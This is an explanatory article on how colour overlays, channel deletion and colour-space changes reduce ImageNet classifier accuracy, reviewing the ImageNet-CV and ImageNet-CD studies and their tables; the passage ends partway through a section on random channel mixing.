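# How colour distortions of RGB images reduce the accuracy of image classifiers

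## RGB images, image classifiers and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. They do well on photographs that resemble those examples, but often much worse when the colours change, for example when someone tints the picture, deletes one of its colour channels or rotates its hues, or when the camera corrects for the wrong kind of light. A person can usually still recognise the object in the altered picture. Understanding the experiments that measure and explain this loss of accuracy requires some terms from image processing and machine learning.

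### Pixels, channels and colour spaces

A greyscale image is a grid of pixels, each holding one intensity, which in the usual 8-bit format runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image needs three such grids, called RGB channels, for red, green and blue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) treats a colour image as an array with three dimensions: height, width and channel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers.

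Most camera sensors sit behind a mosaic of tiny colour filters, the Bayer pattern, so the camera measures only one of the three colour values, red, green or blue, at each point. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, a documentation page for a widely used image-processing library, explains that software then fills in the missing values from one, two or four neighbouring points of the right colour. The camera also rescales the channels to compensate for the colour of the light (white balance) and stores the result on a nonlinear scale. *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, from the web standards body W3C, gives the formula that converts stored values back to light levels. For all but the darkest values, the formula divides the stored number by 255, adds 0.055, divides by 1.055 and raises the result to the power 2.4. A stored value of 120, which is 47% of the maximum, therefore represents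 only about 19% of the maximum light.

A pixel with red 120, green 80 and blue 40, written (120, 80, 40), is a medium brown. The order of the three numbers is only a convention, and Birchfield warns that OpenCV loads photographs with blue first while other Python imaging libraries use red first. If a programmer forgets to swap them, the brown becomes (40, 80, 120), a dull blue. Red and blue are exchanged in the rest of the picture too, but the outlines stay in place. Arithmetic can also distort colours. An 8-bit number cannot exceed 255, so adding 80 to a pixel value of 220 gives 255 in OpenCV, which clips the excess, and 44 in the array library NumPy, which wraps round to 0 after 255.

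RGB values combine colour and brightness. Dimming the lamp over a brown table lowers all three values, although the table is as brown as before. Some other colour spaces (coordinate systems for the same colours) put brightness in one coordinate and colour in the other two.

HSV stands for hue, saturation and value. In OpenCV's formulas, value is the largest of the three channels, scaled to between 0 and 1. For a brown pixel with (R, G, B) = (120, 80, 40), it is 120/255 = 0.47. Saturation measures distance from grey. It is the difference between the largest and smallest channels divided by the largest, here (120 − 40)/120 = 0.67. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest channel, the angle is 60° × (G − B)/(max − min), here 60° × 40/80 = 30°, which is orange, because brown is dark orange. Value is a crude measure of lightness,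 since pure blue and pure white both have a value of 1.

YCbCr, the colour space used by JPEG files and most video, is better in this respect. Its first channel, Y or luma, is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. The brown pixel has a luma of 87, compared with 29 for pure blue and 255 for white. The other two channels, Cb = 0.564(B − Y) + 128 and Cr = 0.713(R − Y) + 128, measure how far blue and red differ from the luma. Both are 128 for a grey pixel. The brown pixel has a Cb of 101 and a Cr of 151, so it has less blue and more red than a grey of the same luma.

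CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976, aims to match human perception: a step of a given size should look equally large anywhere in the space. It achieves this only roughly, and worst among the blues. L* runs from black at 0 to white at 100, a* from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The conversion first undoes the curved scale. It then takes weighted sums of the three channels to get the standard quantities X, Y and Z (this Y is true luminance, where the Y of YCbCr is only an approximation), divides them by their values for white, and takes cube roots. For all but very dark colours:

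L* = 116 Y^(1/3) − 16

a* = 500 (X^(1/3) − Y^(1/3))

b* = 200 (Y^(1/3) − Z^(1/3))

The brown pixel has L* = 37.6, a* = 12.5 and b* = 29.9, which means it is fairly dark, slightly red and distinctly yellow. The formulas in OpenCV leave out the first step, so applying them as printed to stored pixel values gives an L* near 65, which is far too light.

### What a classifier returns

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes a network as a function f that turns an input x, the full list of pixel values, into K scores, one for each class. The decision is the class with the highest score:

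F(x) = argmax_k f_k(x)

Most networks rescale each channel before the first layer so that values in the training images average about zero. The softmax function can convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users often read as probabilities. This doesn't change which class has the highest score. A tint changes x and so shifts all the scores, but the predicted class changes only if another class's score becomes the highest. The basic classifier always returns one of its K classes, even when the image is a grey rectangle.

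In most research on colour, K is 1,000 because the images come from ImageNet. The full database holds over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test vision models. Researchers usually use the name for a 1,000-class subset from an annual competition, which began in 2010 and attracted more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) gives the split as 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Simonyan and Zisserman therefore used the validation set as their test set for most experiments. Most studies of colour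 distortion also test on the validation set, which has 50 images per class.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The competition ranked entries mainly by top-5 accuracy, a more lenient measure that accepts the correct class anywhere among the five highest scores. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the undistorted images. Two common measures of a distortion's effect are the accuracy drop, which is the difference between clean and distorted accuracy in percentage points, and retained accuracy, which is distorted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. These measures can rank models differently. A network that falls from 80% to 60% loses more points than one that falls from 57% to 40% (20 against 17), but it also retains more of its accuracy (75% against about 70%).

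Training a network means adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until it labels the training images well. Developers often publish these pretrained weights so that others can use them without repeating the training. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) ran pretrained networks from two public libraries on recoloured photographs. This design requires no further training. For any one network, the weights and labels stay fixed and only the pixels change, so any loss of accuracy must come from the pixels. The design is less useful for comparing networks, because they differ in how they were trained as well as in architecture.

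### Three families of model

Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. At each position, the first layer adds up the weighted red, green and blue values under the grid, and later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG networks are convolutional, as is ResNet, whose "skip connections" carry a layer's input past the layer and made it practical to train networks of 152 layers.

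Vision transformers, which date from 2020, cut the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and convert the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector. Each layer then updates every patch's vector with information from all the other patches, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values.

Image-text models learn from pictures paired with captions instead of labels from a fixed list of classes. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has one network for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million pairs so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP returns the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

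### The same object in different colours

Modas points out that test accuracy normally measures performance on images that were not used in training but come from the same distribution, which means roughly that the same kinds of camera, subject and lighting appear in the same proportions. An image is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. The term covers two situations that call for different behaviour.

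In a covariate shift, the probability P(x) of meeting an image x differs between training and use, but the probability P(y | x) that label y is correct for that image stays the same. For example, pictures of a goldfish behind green glass are rare in the training set, but "goldfish" is still the correct label and is on the classifier's list of labels. When a new class appears, such as a device invented after the list was drawn up, the correct label is missing. Every label the classifier can return is then wrong, and the best it could do is flag the image as unfamiliar. Work on colour distortion deals with covariate shift, so top-1 accuracy remains a sensible measure there. Hu and Shi (2022) base their study, *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, on the same premise, that accuracy falls when the test data shift away from the training data, even if the content of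 the picture is unchanged.

Colour is one of many sources of such shifts. Modas mentions a fish on a grass field that a network labels as a rabbit, and notes that networks lose accuracy even on new, unaltered photographs collected in the same way as the training set. He also discusses adversarial examples, which are easy to confuse with colour distortions. An adversarial attacker starts from a particular image and a particular network, and searches for the change δ that most increases the network's error while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε, which is often so low that nobody can see the difference. A tint, by contrast, is plainly visible, and the experimenter applies the same tint to every image without using the network to choose it.

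### When recolouring changes the label

All of this assumes that recolouring an image does not change its correct label. That is true when shape, parts or texture determine what the object is, as with a mug under a purple tint, but not when the label depends on colour. Rotating the hues in a photograph of a ripe tomato by 120° turns the red to green. If the task is to sort ripe fruit from unripe, the correct label has changed, and a classifier that still returns "ripe" is wrong. Pathologists also rely on colour when they stain tissue. In one common method, a brown stain marks the cells that contain a given protein and a blue stain colours the rest, so a shift from brown towards blue can make a positive sample look negative. De and Pedersen give the diagnosis of plant disease as another example, because it depends on small changes of colour. They argue that in face analysis, by contrast, sensitivity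 to colour would make a system unfair.

The same problem can arise in training. De and Pedersen cite work by Guo and colleagues suggesting that swapping the colour distributions of training images can change their correct labels. AugMix, a training recipe that shows a network altered copies of its images, leaves out colour operations for that reason.

Hu and Shi judge from sample pictures that their tints leave the meaning of an image intact. This seems right for the great majority of ImageNet classes, but it is doubtful for a handful that colour helps define, such as red wine, the Granny Smith apple, and the red, grey and Arctic foxes, which are separate classes. A small part of any measured accuracy drop may therefore come from pictures that a person would relabel too. Colour can also be a useful clue without defining the class. Buhrmester and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments De and Pedersen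 summarise, found that networks relied heavily on colour for wild animals such as deer and foxes, and for landscapes and deserts. Errors caused by losing such a clue are genuine failures, since a recoloured deer is still a deer.

### From blur and noise to colour

Researchers were late to study colour distortions systematically. In 2016 Dodge and Karam tested four networks on ImageNet photographs with blur, noise, altered contrast and two kinds of compression, and found that blur and noise reduced accuracy most. A year later they reported that people classified distorted images more accurately than networks did, though the two were about equal on good-quality images. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test set with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Meanwhile, work on colour was scattered. Hu and Shi credit Dosovitskiy and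 Brox (2016) with first showing that an object is harder to classify when its colour differs from that of the training examples. They also cite a 2020 attack by Kantipudi and colleagues that altered colour channels and cut the accuracy of three families of network by 41% on average. When De and Pedersen published ImageNet-CD in 2021, with 49,101 validation images in 15 colour-distorted versions, they knew of no earlier dataset devoted to colour. In 2022 Hu and Shi published ImageNet-CV, which overlays 27 uniform colours on each of 50,000 images.

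## The 27 colour overlays of ImageNet-CV

Hu and Shi applied all 27 overlays of ImageNet-CV at the same strength. Three of them (black, grey and white) have no tint, so they help separate the effect of colour from the loss of contrast that any overlay causes. Hu and Shi also used the test set to compare network designs, depths and training recipes, but its most distinctive results concern the colours.

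### Construction

Hu and Shi picked 50 photographs at random from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 50,000 in all. Each channel of an overlay colour C(r, g, b) is set to 0, 127 or 255, which gives 27 colours. Six are fully saturated primaries and their opposites: red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. Three are achromatic, and the other 18 are intermediate colours such as orange, C(255, 127, 0), and dark red, C(127, 0, 0). Applying every colour to every photograph produces 1.35 million tinted images.

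An overlay replaces each channel value x with a weighted average of x and the overlay's value c for that channel:

x' = (1 − a)x + a c

The opacity a is the weight of the overlay colour. For example, if a pure green overlay, C(0, 255, 0), with a = 0.4 covers the brown pixel (120, 80, 40), red becomes 0.6 × 120 = 72, green becomes 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 255 = 150, and blue becomes 0.6 × 40 = 24. The hue angle changes from 30° to about 97°, so the new pixel, (72, 150, 24), is a strong yellowish green.

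The formula multiplies every difference between pixels by 0.6, so two pixels that were 100 levels apart in a channel end up 60 apart. This loss of contrast is the same for all 27 colours. The formula also adds a constant to each channel that depends on the overlay colour. Pure green adds 102 to the green channel and nothing to the others, while white adds 102 to all three. Black, grey and white therefore serve as achromatic controls, which reduce contrast and may darken or lighten the picture but do not tint it.

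Hu and Shi describe the overlays as having a "transparency of 0.4", which could mean that either the colour or the photograph has the weight 0.4. Taken literally, a sheet with a transparency of 0.4 lets through 40% of the photograph, so a would be 0.6 and the brown pixel would become (48, 185, 16). Two related papers suggest the weaker overlay, in which the colour has the weight 0.4. One of them, *Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022), from the same month, describes a set called ImageNet-CF with the same recipe and size. Hu and Shi set the film's intensity to 0.4 in that paper, where a higher intensity means a less transparent film. ResNet50, a 50-layer network, has exactly the same accuracy on both sets under magenta, so they are probably the same images.

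The other evidence comes from *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which multiplied the pixel values of 50,000 photographs by various factors. Multiplying by 0.6 has the same effect as a black overlay with a = 0.4. ResNet50 scored 82.79% on the photographs darkened by this factor and 82.65% under the black overlay of ImageNet-CV, and the results for five other networks also agree to within 0.4 points. With a = 0.6, the black overlay would have multiplied pixel values by 0.4, but ResNet50 had already fallen to 79.99% at a factor of 0.5. The colour therefore almost certainly had the weight 0.4 in the main results.

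### Tint and contrast

ResNet50 classifies 85.83% of the undistorted photographs correctly. Under the three achromatic controls it scores between 79% and 83%, a drop of roughly 3 to 7 points. Pure green cuts its accuracy to 51.72% and magenta to 49.27%, drops of 34.1 and 36.6 points. The network keeps 96% of its clean accuracy under black, 60% under green and 57% under magenta.

Since every overlay reduces contrast by the same amount, lost contrast alone cannot explain the much larger drops. Under the green overlay, the tint lowers ResNet50's accuracy by at least another 27 points. The two effects may not add up exactly, because a tint might lower accuracy less in a full-contrast picture. ImageNet-CV cannot test this, as it has no overlay that adds a tint without reducing contrast. Even so, the gap is wide. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also multiplied every pixel value by 2.9, which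 turns every value above 87 into 255 and so wipes out much of the detail in a normal photograph. ResNet50 still scored 53.92% on those images, slightly more than under the green overlay.

ImageNet-CV has only one opacity, but Hu and Shi varied it in their colour-film paper, using 1,000 photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly without a film. Even at an opacity of 0.1, which shifts a channel by at most 25 levels, the network misclassified 15.8% of them. The share rose to 27.6% at 0.2, 38.9% at 0.3, 54.6% at 0.4, 69.2% at 0.5, 82.1% at 0.6 and 92.4% at 0.7. Hu and Shi do not say which colours the films had, so these results are hard to compare with those for particular overlays.

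Hu and Shi's table comparing ResNets of five depths shows the effect of each channel most clearly. It lists all 27 overlays again for each depth. Some of its ResNet50 figures conflict with those in the main table, but all the ResNet50 figures in the depth table come from a single network and can be compared with one another. The cells give top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Red and green levels of the overlay | Blue 0 | Blue 127 | Blue 255 |
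|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0, green 0 | 71.96 | 60.29 | 48.87 |
| Red 0, green 127 | 64.68 | 65.18 | 57.65 |
| Red 0, green 255 | 52.16 | 52.47 | 49.55 |
| Red 127, green 0 | 61.12 | 58.20 | 49.42 |
| Red 127, green 127 | 67.13 | 77.31 | 63.78 |
| Red 127, green 255 | 52.35 | 59.10 | 58.04 |
| Red 255, green 0 | 51.83 | 50.71 | 45.33 |
| Red 255, green 127 | 55.34 | 60.52 | 51.69 |
| Red 255, green 255 | 42.97 | 56.14 | 64.14 |

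Accuracy is 71.96% with a black overlay. Raising one channel from 0 to 127 and then to 255 lowers it to 61.12% and then 51.83% for red, 64.68% and then 52.16% for green, and 60.29% and then 48.87% for blue. Each channel reduces accuracy by a similar amount overall, about 20 points for red and green and 23 for blue.

Raising a channel can also increase accuracy, if it makes the overlay more neutral. When red and green are both at 127, raising blue from 0 to 127 changes the overlay from olive to grey and increases accuracy from 67.13% to 77.31%. When red and green are both at 255, raising blue from 0 to 255 changes it from yellow to white and increases accuracy from 42.97% to 64.14%. Accuracy depends most on how unequal the overlay's three channels are, and drops by about ten points for each level of difference between the highest and lowest. ResNet50 averages 71.1% over the three overlays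 with equal channels, 60.5% over the twelve with a difference of one level, and 50.7% over the twelve with one channel at 0 and another at 255.

Lightness also affects accuracy. In this table, the white overlay lowers ResNet50's accuracy by almost eight points more than the black one does, and a few weak tints, such as olive, lower it less than white does. A bright, saturated colour such as yellow reduces accuracy through both its lightness and its saturation.

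### Is green the most harmful colour?

Pure green gives the lowest accuracy for only three of the six networks in the main table, although Hu and Shi conclude that green does the most harm. They suggest as a reason that ImageNet has too many green training images. ResNet50 is not one of the three networks, and in the colour-film paper Hu and Shi name magenta as the most harmful colour for it. The depth table supports their conclusion about green even less. In that table, yellow is the worst overlay for four of the five ResNets and magenta for the fifth, and eight overlays lower ResNet50's accuracy more than pure green does.

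The explanation reasonably assumes that the colours in the training images shape what a network responds to. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found some evidence for this inside CLIP. For each unit of the image network, they collected the 100 image patches that activated it most strongly and measured how much its response fell when the patches were grey. The distribution of hues that the colour-selective units preferred closely followed the distribution of hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965.

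That finding doesn't show that a common colour makes a harmful overlay. One could equally argue the reverse, because if many of the training pictures were green, a green cast ought to resemble them more than a magenta one would. The average ImageNet picture is also a slightly warm grey, not green. PyTorch's *torchvision.models* documentation gives channel averages of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, or about (124, 116, 104) on the usual 0–255 scale. ImageNet could still contain many green landscapes that other pictures balance out, so the average is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the explanation.

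The bigger difficulty is magenta, the opposite of green, which raises red and blue but harms ResNet50 about as much as green does. One possible explanation for both is that photographs rarely vary in either direction. The image-processing library ChainerCV includes the principal components of ImageNet's pixel colours (the three independent directions in which they vary) and the variance along each. When each channel runs from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.2175 from dark to light, 0.0188 from red to blue and only 0.0045 from green to magenta.

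The variance of 0.0045 along the green–magenta direction corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.067. A pure green overlay with a = 0.4 moves an average ImageNet pixel by about 0.32 in this direction, or nearly five standard deviations, and a magenta overlay moves it about as far the other way. Red and blue overlays move it only about two and a half standard deviations along the green–magenta direction, plus about two along the red–blue one. By this rough measure, green and magenta casts are the furthest from the network's training images.

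Training may also make networks more sensitive in this direction. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports that training on RGB images increased the proportion of units tuned to green and magenta, and that the main colour opposition in the trained networks was between those two.

This explanation fits the main table better than an excess of green images does, but it remains a conjecture. It does not explain why yellow is the worst colour in the depth table, unless yellow's brightness makes up the difference. A tint can also cause errors by making a picture resemble a particular class. In the colour-film paper, a blue film led ResNet50 to label a mud turtle as a jellyfish. Hu and Shi point out, citing De and Pedersen, that most training pictures of jellyfish have blue backgrounds. One could test for a similar effect with green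 by checking whether the wrong answers under a green overlay are concentrated in classes that usually appear among leaves or grass.

### Training images and conflicting tables

The accuracies on the undistorted photographs are suspiciously high. AlexNet scores 71.59% on them, but De and Pedersen measured 56.7% on the undistorted validation images of ImageNet-CD. The ResNets also score higher here than in the validation results that PyTorch publishes for its pretrained weights.

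Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, offers a likely reason. He ran PyTorch's pretrained networks on the validation set and on all 1,281,167 training images, and they were far more accurate on the training images. Two of these networks also appear in Hu and Shi's tables, and the ImageNet-CV accuracy of both is much closer to the training accuracy than to the validation accuracy. All figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

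| Network | Undistorted photographs in ImageNet-CV | Validation images (PyTorch) | Training images (Rohlfs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 71.59 | 56.55 | 73.2 |
| ResNet18 | 77.90 | 69.76 | – |
| ResNet34 | 83.21 | 73.30 | – |
| ResNet50 | 85.83 | 76.15 | – |
| ResNet101 | 88.51 | 77.37 | 90.0 |
| ResNet152 | 88.92 | 78.31 | – |

The photographs probably come from the training set, as Hu and Shi's random selection also suggests. The validation set has only 50 images per class, which would have left nothing to pick at random, and the test set has no public labels. Small differences in how the researchers resized and cropped the pictures could explain the remaining gap of about 1.5 percentage points between the ImageNet-CV figures and Rohlfs's.

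If the photographs come from the training set, ImageNet-CV measures how well a network recognises tinted versions of photographs it was trained on. The network may benefit from details it learned from those photographs, and if so, its accuracy under an overlay would be lower on new ones. The drop caused by the overlay could be larger or smaller, because clean accuracy would be lower too. The size of this benefit varies between networks. Rohlfs found a gap between training and validation accuracy of 16.6 points for AlexNet but only 7.3 for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. Comparisons between networks on ImageNet-CV are therefore less reliable than comparisons between colours on one network.

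The second problem is that the main table and the depth table give different accuracies for ResNet50 under the same overlays. Its clean accuracy is 85.83% in both, which suggests that the network and photographs were the same. Under the black overlay, however, its accuracy is 82.65% in the main table and 71.96% in the depth table. The magenta figures differ by about four points (49.27% and 45.33%), and the green figures by less than half a point (51.72% and 52.16%). Hu and Shi do not explain the differences.

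Chance cannot account for a gap of almost eleven points, because random variation in an accuracy of this size is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 photographs. When Hu and colleagues drew a new sample of photographs for the brightness test, ResNet50's clean accuracy was 85.75%, almost the same as before. A stronger overlay in the depth table would explain why black did more harm there, but it should also have made accuracy under the green overlay much lower. The brightness test supports the main table's figure for black. There is no similar test for the tinted overlays, so it is unclear which set of figures is right for them.

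The contrast between tinted and neutral overlays holds despite both problems. Within each table, one network classified the same 50,000 photographs under every colour, so the use of training images gives no colour an obvious advantage. Black, grey and white all do much less harm than green or magenta in both tables. The size of the gap is less certain, because accuracy under the worst achromatic control is at least 27 points higher than under pure green in the main table but only 12 points higher in the depth table. Errors also clearly tend to rise as the overlay becomes more saturated. The exact accuracies are not reliable estimates for new photographs, and the order of the most harmful colours differs between the tables.

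### Coloured filters in front of a camera

Hu and Shi also tested the distortion with real filters. They covered a camera with translucent coloured filters, photographed street signs and a rubbish bin (the ImageNet class is "ashcan"), and gave the pictures to ResNet50. The network labelled a street sign as a scoreboard in one picture and as a coral reef in another. Hu and Shi report no count of successes and failures, so these examples show that a real filter can cause such errors but not how often.

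The colour-film paper reports counts, although for a different kind of test. Hu and Shi used a program to search for the colour and opacity most likely to make ResNet50 misclassify a particular picture. The program chose among all 16.8 million RGB colours at four opacities. It began with a population of random films, discarded the 10% that left the network most confident in the correct label, and recombined and mutated the rest until one film produced an error. In simulation, this succeeded for 95.9% of 1,000 photographs. Hu and Shi then printed films in the colours the program found and held them in front of an iPhone 6s. ResNet50 misclassified 21 of 26 pictures taken indoors (80.8%) and 91 of 105 taken outdoors (86.7%). For a stop sign, the films caused errors in 85.2% of pictures taken head-on, 77.8% at an angle of 30° and 85.2% at 45°.

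These rates are much higher than the error rates in ImageNet-CV because the program picked each film to make the network fail, which makes this an adversarial attack. An arbitrary piece of coloured plastic would cause fewer errors on average. The trials show that a uniform tint can still cause errors after printing, lighting and the camera's processing, even though the printed colours did not exactly match the simulated ones.

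A clear green filter absorbs red and blue light, so the dark parts of the scene stay dark. The overlay formula instead adds green everywhere and turns a black pixel into (0, 102, 0), much as coloured haze would. Translucent film scatters some light across the whole picture, so it resembles the overlay more closely than a clear filter does.

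## Removing and mixing colour channels

A colour overlay weakens the differences between pixels within each channel. Deleting a channel removes all the differences within it, and mixing channels moves detail from one channel into another.

De and Pedersen tested the deletion of colour channels with ImageNet-CD, which they built from ImageNet's validation images. The networks had not trained on these photographs, whereas they had probably trained on those in ImageNet-CV. De and Pedersen excluded greyscale pictures, which have no colour to distort, and kept 49,101 of the 50,000 images, with 35 to 50 in each class. They made 15 altered versions of every photograph, each at a single strength, so the test set cannot show how accuracy falls as a distortion grows.

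### The fifteen versions

Six of the versions have one or two RGB channels set to 0. Removing red gives a picture a cyan cast, removing green makes it magenta, and removing blue makes it yellow. Removing two channels leaves the picture entirely red, green or blue. De and Pedersen mention faulty sensors and colour filters as natural causes of altered colours.

De and Pedersen made six more versions, each by setting one coordinate of another colour space to 0 and converting the result back to RGB. A hue of 0 is red, so every coloured pixel turns red while greys stay grey. A saturation of 0 gives a grey picture. Setting a* to 0 removes the contrast between green and red, and setting b* to 0 removes the contrast between blue and yellow. Cb and Cr have a neutral value of 128, which would leave grey objects grey. De and Pedersen describe yellow and cyan tinges, so they probably used 0, which pushes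 every pixel to an extreme of that coordinate.

The last three versions are milder. One restricts the picture to the colours that a newspaper press can print. Another adds random noise to Cb and Cr but not to luma. The third reduces the picture to 64 colours, found by grouping similar pixels with the k-means clustering algorithm.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for three of the six older networks that De and Pedersen tested. Their ResNet is probably the 152-layer version, since its accuracy on undistorted images matches PyTorch's published figure for that version. The second column shows the brown pixel (120, 80, 40) after conversion with the standard formulas.

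| Version | Brown pixel becomes | ResNet | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (120, 80, 40) | 78.3 | 69.8 | 56.7 |
| No red (cyan) | (0, 80, 40) | 60.6 | 52.6 | 12.8 |
| No green (magenta) | (120, 0, 40) | 48.6 | 52.5 | 4.2 |
| No blue (yellow) | (120, 80, 0) | 67.0 | 60.3 | 23.3 |
| Red only | (120, 0, 0) | 43.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Green only | (0, 80, 0) | 44.4 | 51.6 | 4.6 |
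| Blue only | (0, 0, 40) | 18.6 | 22.6 | 0.9 |
| Hue 0 | (120, 40, 40) | 67.6 | 65.7 | 35.6 |
| Saturation 0 | (120, 120, 120) | 67.4 | 58.9 | 32.6 |
| a* 0 | (103, 87, 39) | 72.0 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| b* 0 | (108, 81, 89) | 69.8 | 65.8 | 41.5 |
| Cb 0 | (120, 115, 0) | 57.9 | 57.3 | 11.8 |
| Cr 0 | (0, 188, 40) | 39.4 | 41.6 | 4.15 |
| Newspaper gamut | – | 71.6 | 65.7 | 38.4 |
| Noise in Cb and Cr | – | 76.8 | 68.6 | 54.6 |
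| 64 colours | – | 76.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

Noise in the colour channels and the reduction to 64 colours each lower ResNet's accuracy by less than two points. The newspaper gamut lowers it by 6.7 points and AlexNet's by 18.3. Deleting RGB channels reduces accuracy far more. DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, scores much like ResNet on most versions of the images, while VGG19 and MobileNet score lower. GoogLeNet is less accurate on undistorted images than four of the other five networks, but it scores highest of the six on magenta, red-only, green-only and blue-only images. De and Pedersen also tested newer EfficientNet and NF-Net models, most of which lose considerably less accuracy.

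### Colour and lightness

In the HSV, CIELAB and YCbCr versions, De and Pedersen left the intensity coordinate unchanged so as to alter only colour. This works reasonably well in CIELAB but not in HSV, where value is just the largest of the three RGB channels. The brown pixel has a luma of 87, but zeroing its saturation raises this to 120 and zeroing its hue lowers it to 64. Zeroing Cr raises the luma to 115, because the conversion back to RGB gives a negative red value, which software has to clip to 0.

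Setting saturation to zero can erase shapes as well as colour. For example, a stop sign might have a red background of (200, 0, 0) and white letters of (200, 200, 200). Both have the same HSV value, so they become the same light grey and the letters disappear. An ordinary greyscale conversion, based on luma, would give about 60 for the background and 200 for the letters. ResNet's fall from 78.3% to 67.4% without saturation may therefore overstate the effect of losing colour alone. Removing a* or b* in CIELAB avoids most of this problem and reduces ResNet's accuracy by 6.3 and 8.5 points respectively, but each change removes only one of the two dimensions of colour.

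### Why blue alone does so much harm

Removing the green channel lowers ResNet's accuracy by 29.7 points, compared with 17.7 for red and 11.3 for blue. The order is the same for the other five networks, though for GoogLeNet green and red differ by only 0.1 points. Luma also weights green most, then red, then blue, so the deletions that darken the picture most to the human eye also reduce accuracy most.

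Blue-only pictures are very dark. By the channel averages that PyTorch gives for ImageNet, keeping only the blue channel reduces a typical pixel's luma from 117 to 12. The worst result in the table could therefore be due to tint, darkness or both, and ImageNet-CD has no equally dark grey images to separate the two effects. In the brightness test by Hu and colleagues, halving every pixel value lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only about six points, but a blue-only picture keeps just a tenth of its luma.

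Darkness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because luma weights the channels by how bright they look to the human eye, and a network has no such weighting built in. The average raw blue value (104) is almost as high as the average green value (116), yet ResNet scores 18.6% with blue alone and 44.4% with green alone.

The blue channel alone contains nearly all the information a classifier needs. In *Channel Vision Transformers*, Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos (2023) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet in full colour and then tested it on single channels. Its accuracy fell from 71.49% to 29.39% with red, 33.79% with green and 21.18% with blue. They also trained a separate copy of the network on each channel. When tested on the same channel, these copies reached 70.04% for red, 70.61% for green and 69.47% for blue. Any one channel is nearly sufficient because the three channels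 of an ordinary photograph are strongly correlated. By this comparison, losing the other two channels' information lowers accuracy by about two points at most. The remaining 48 points of the drop on blue occur because the full-colour network was not trained on single-channel images.

The choice of 0 as the replacement value also matters. The usual rescaling shifts each channel's average to about 0, so a channel filled with 0 becomes about −2 at every pixel, a value that occurred in training only where the channel was completely dark. Filling the missing channel with its average would make the input 0 instead, which would probably do less harm.

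Another way to separate the loss of information from the tint is to copy the remaining channel into all three, which gives a grey picture of normal brightness. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) used this method on a system that finds prominences, the loops of gas at the edge of the Sun. It also tested the system with the channels reordered, and the system performed worst with an order that left no channel in its original place. The test set had only 15 images, so this result is just an illustration, but applying the same two manipulations to ImageNet-CD would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the tint.

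### Errors that match the tint

The wrong labels tend to match the image's new colour. De and Pedersen found that networks assigned most blue-only pictures to underwater classes such as jellyfish or to dark night scenes. When they set the hue to red, the wrong labels were often meat market, pomegranate or red wine. They give no counts for individual classes, so the strength of the pattern is unclear, but it is consistent with Hu and Shi's blue film test, in which ResNet50 labelled a mud turtle as a jellyfish.

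CLIP, a more recent model, makes similar mistakes with fruit and vegetables. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of it on 37 kinds. Accuracy was 81.02% on ordinary photographs but 51.25% on pictures collected from the web with search phrases such as "purple lemon". CLIP often chose a class that matched the colour, and its predictions for a yellow aubergine shifted towards lemon. These errors are better evidence of colour's effect than the size of the drop, because the web pictures also include sketches and drawings, which are harder to classify for other reasons. The paper therefore goes too far in attributing the whole 30-point drop to colour.

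In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) set the hue of whole pictures to red, green or blue. This made a vision transformer less accurate at classifying ImageNet photographs, but DETR, a transformer that locates objects in a scene, performed as well as before. The two networks perform different tasks, so the comparison cannot show which part of their design or training causes the difference.

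### Random mixtures of the channels

A deleted channel is an extreme case of a more general operation, in which each new channel is a weighted sum of the old ones. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, chose the weights at random:

R' = s(α₁R + α₂G + α₃B)/3 + b

G' = s(β₁R + β₂G + β₃B)/3 + b

B' = s(γ₁R + γ₂G + γ₃B)/3 + b

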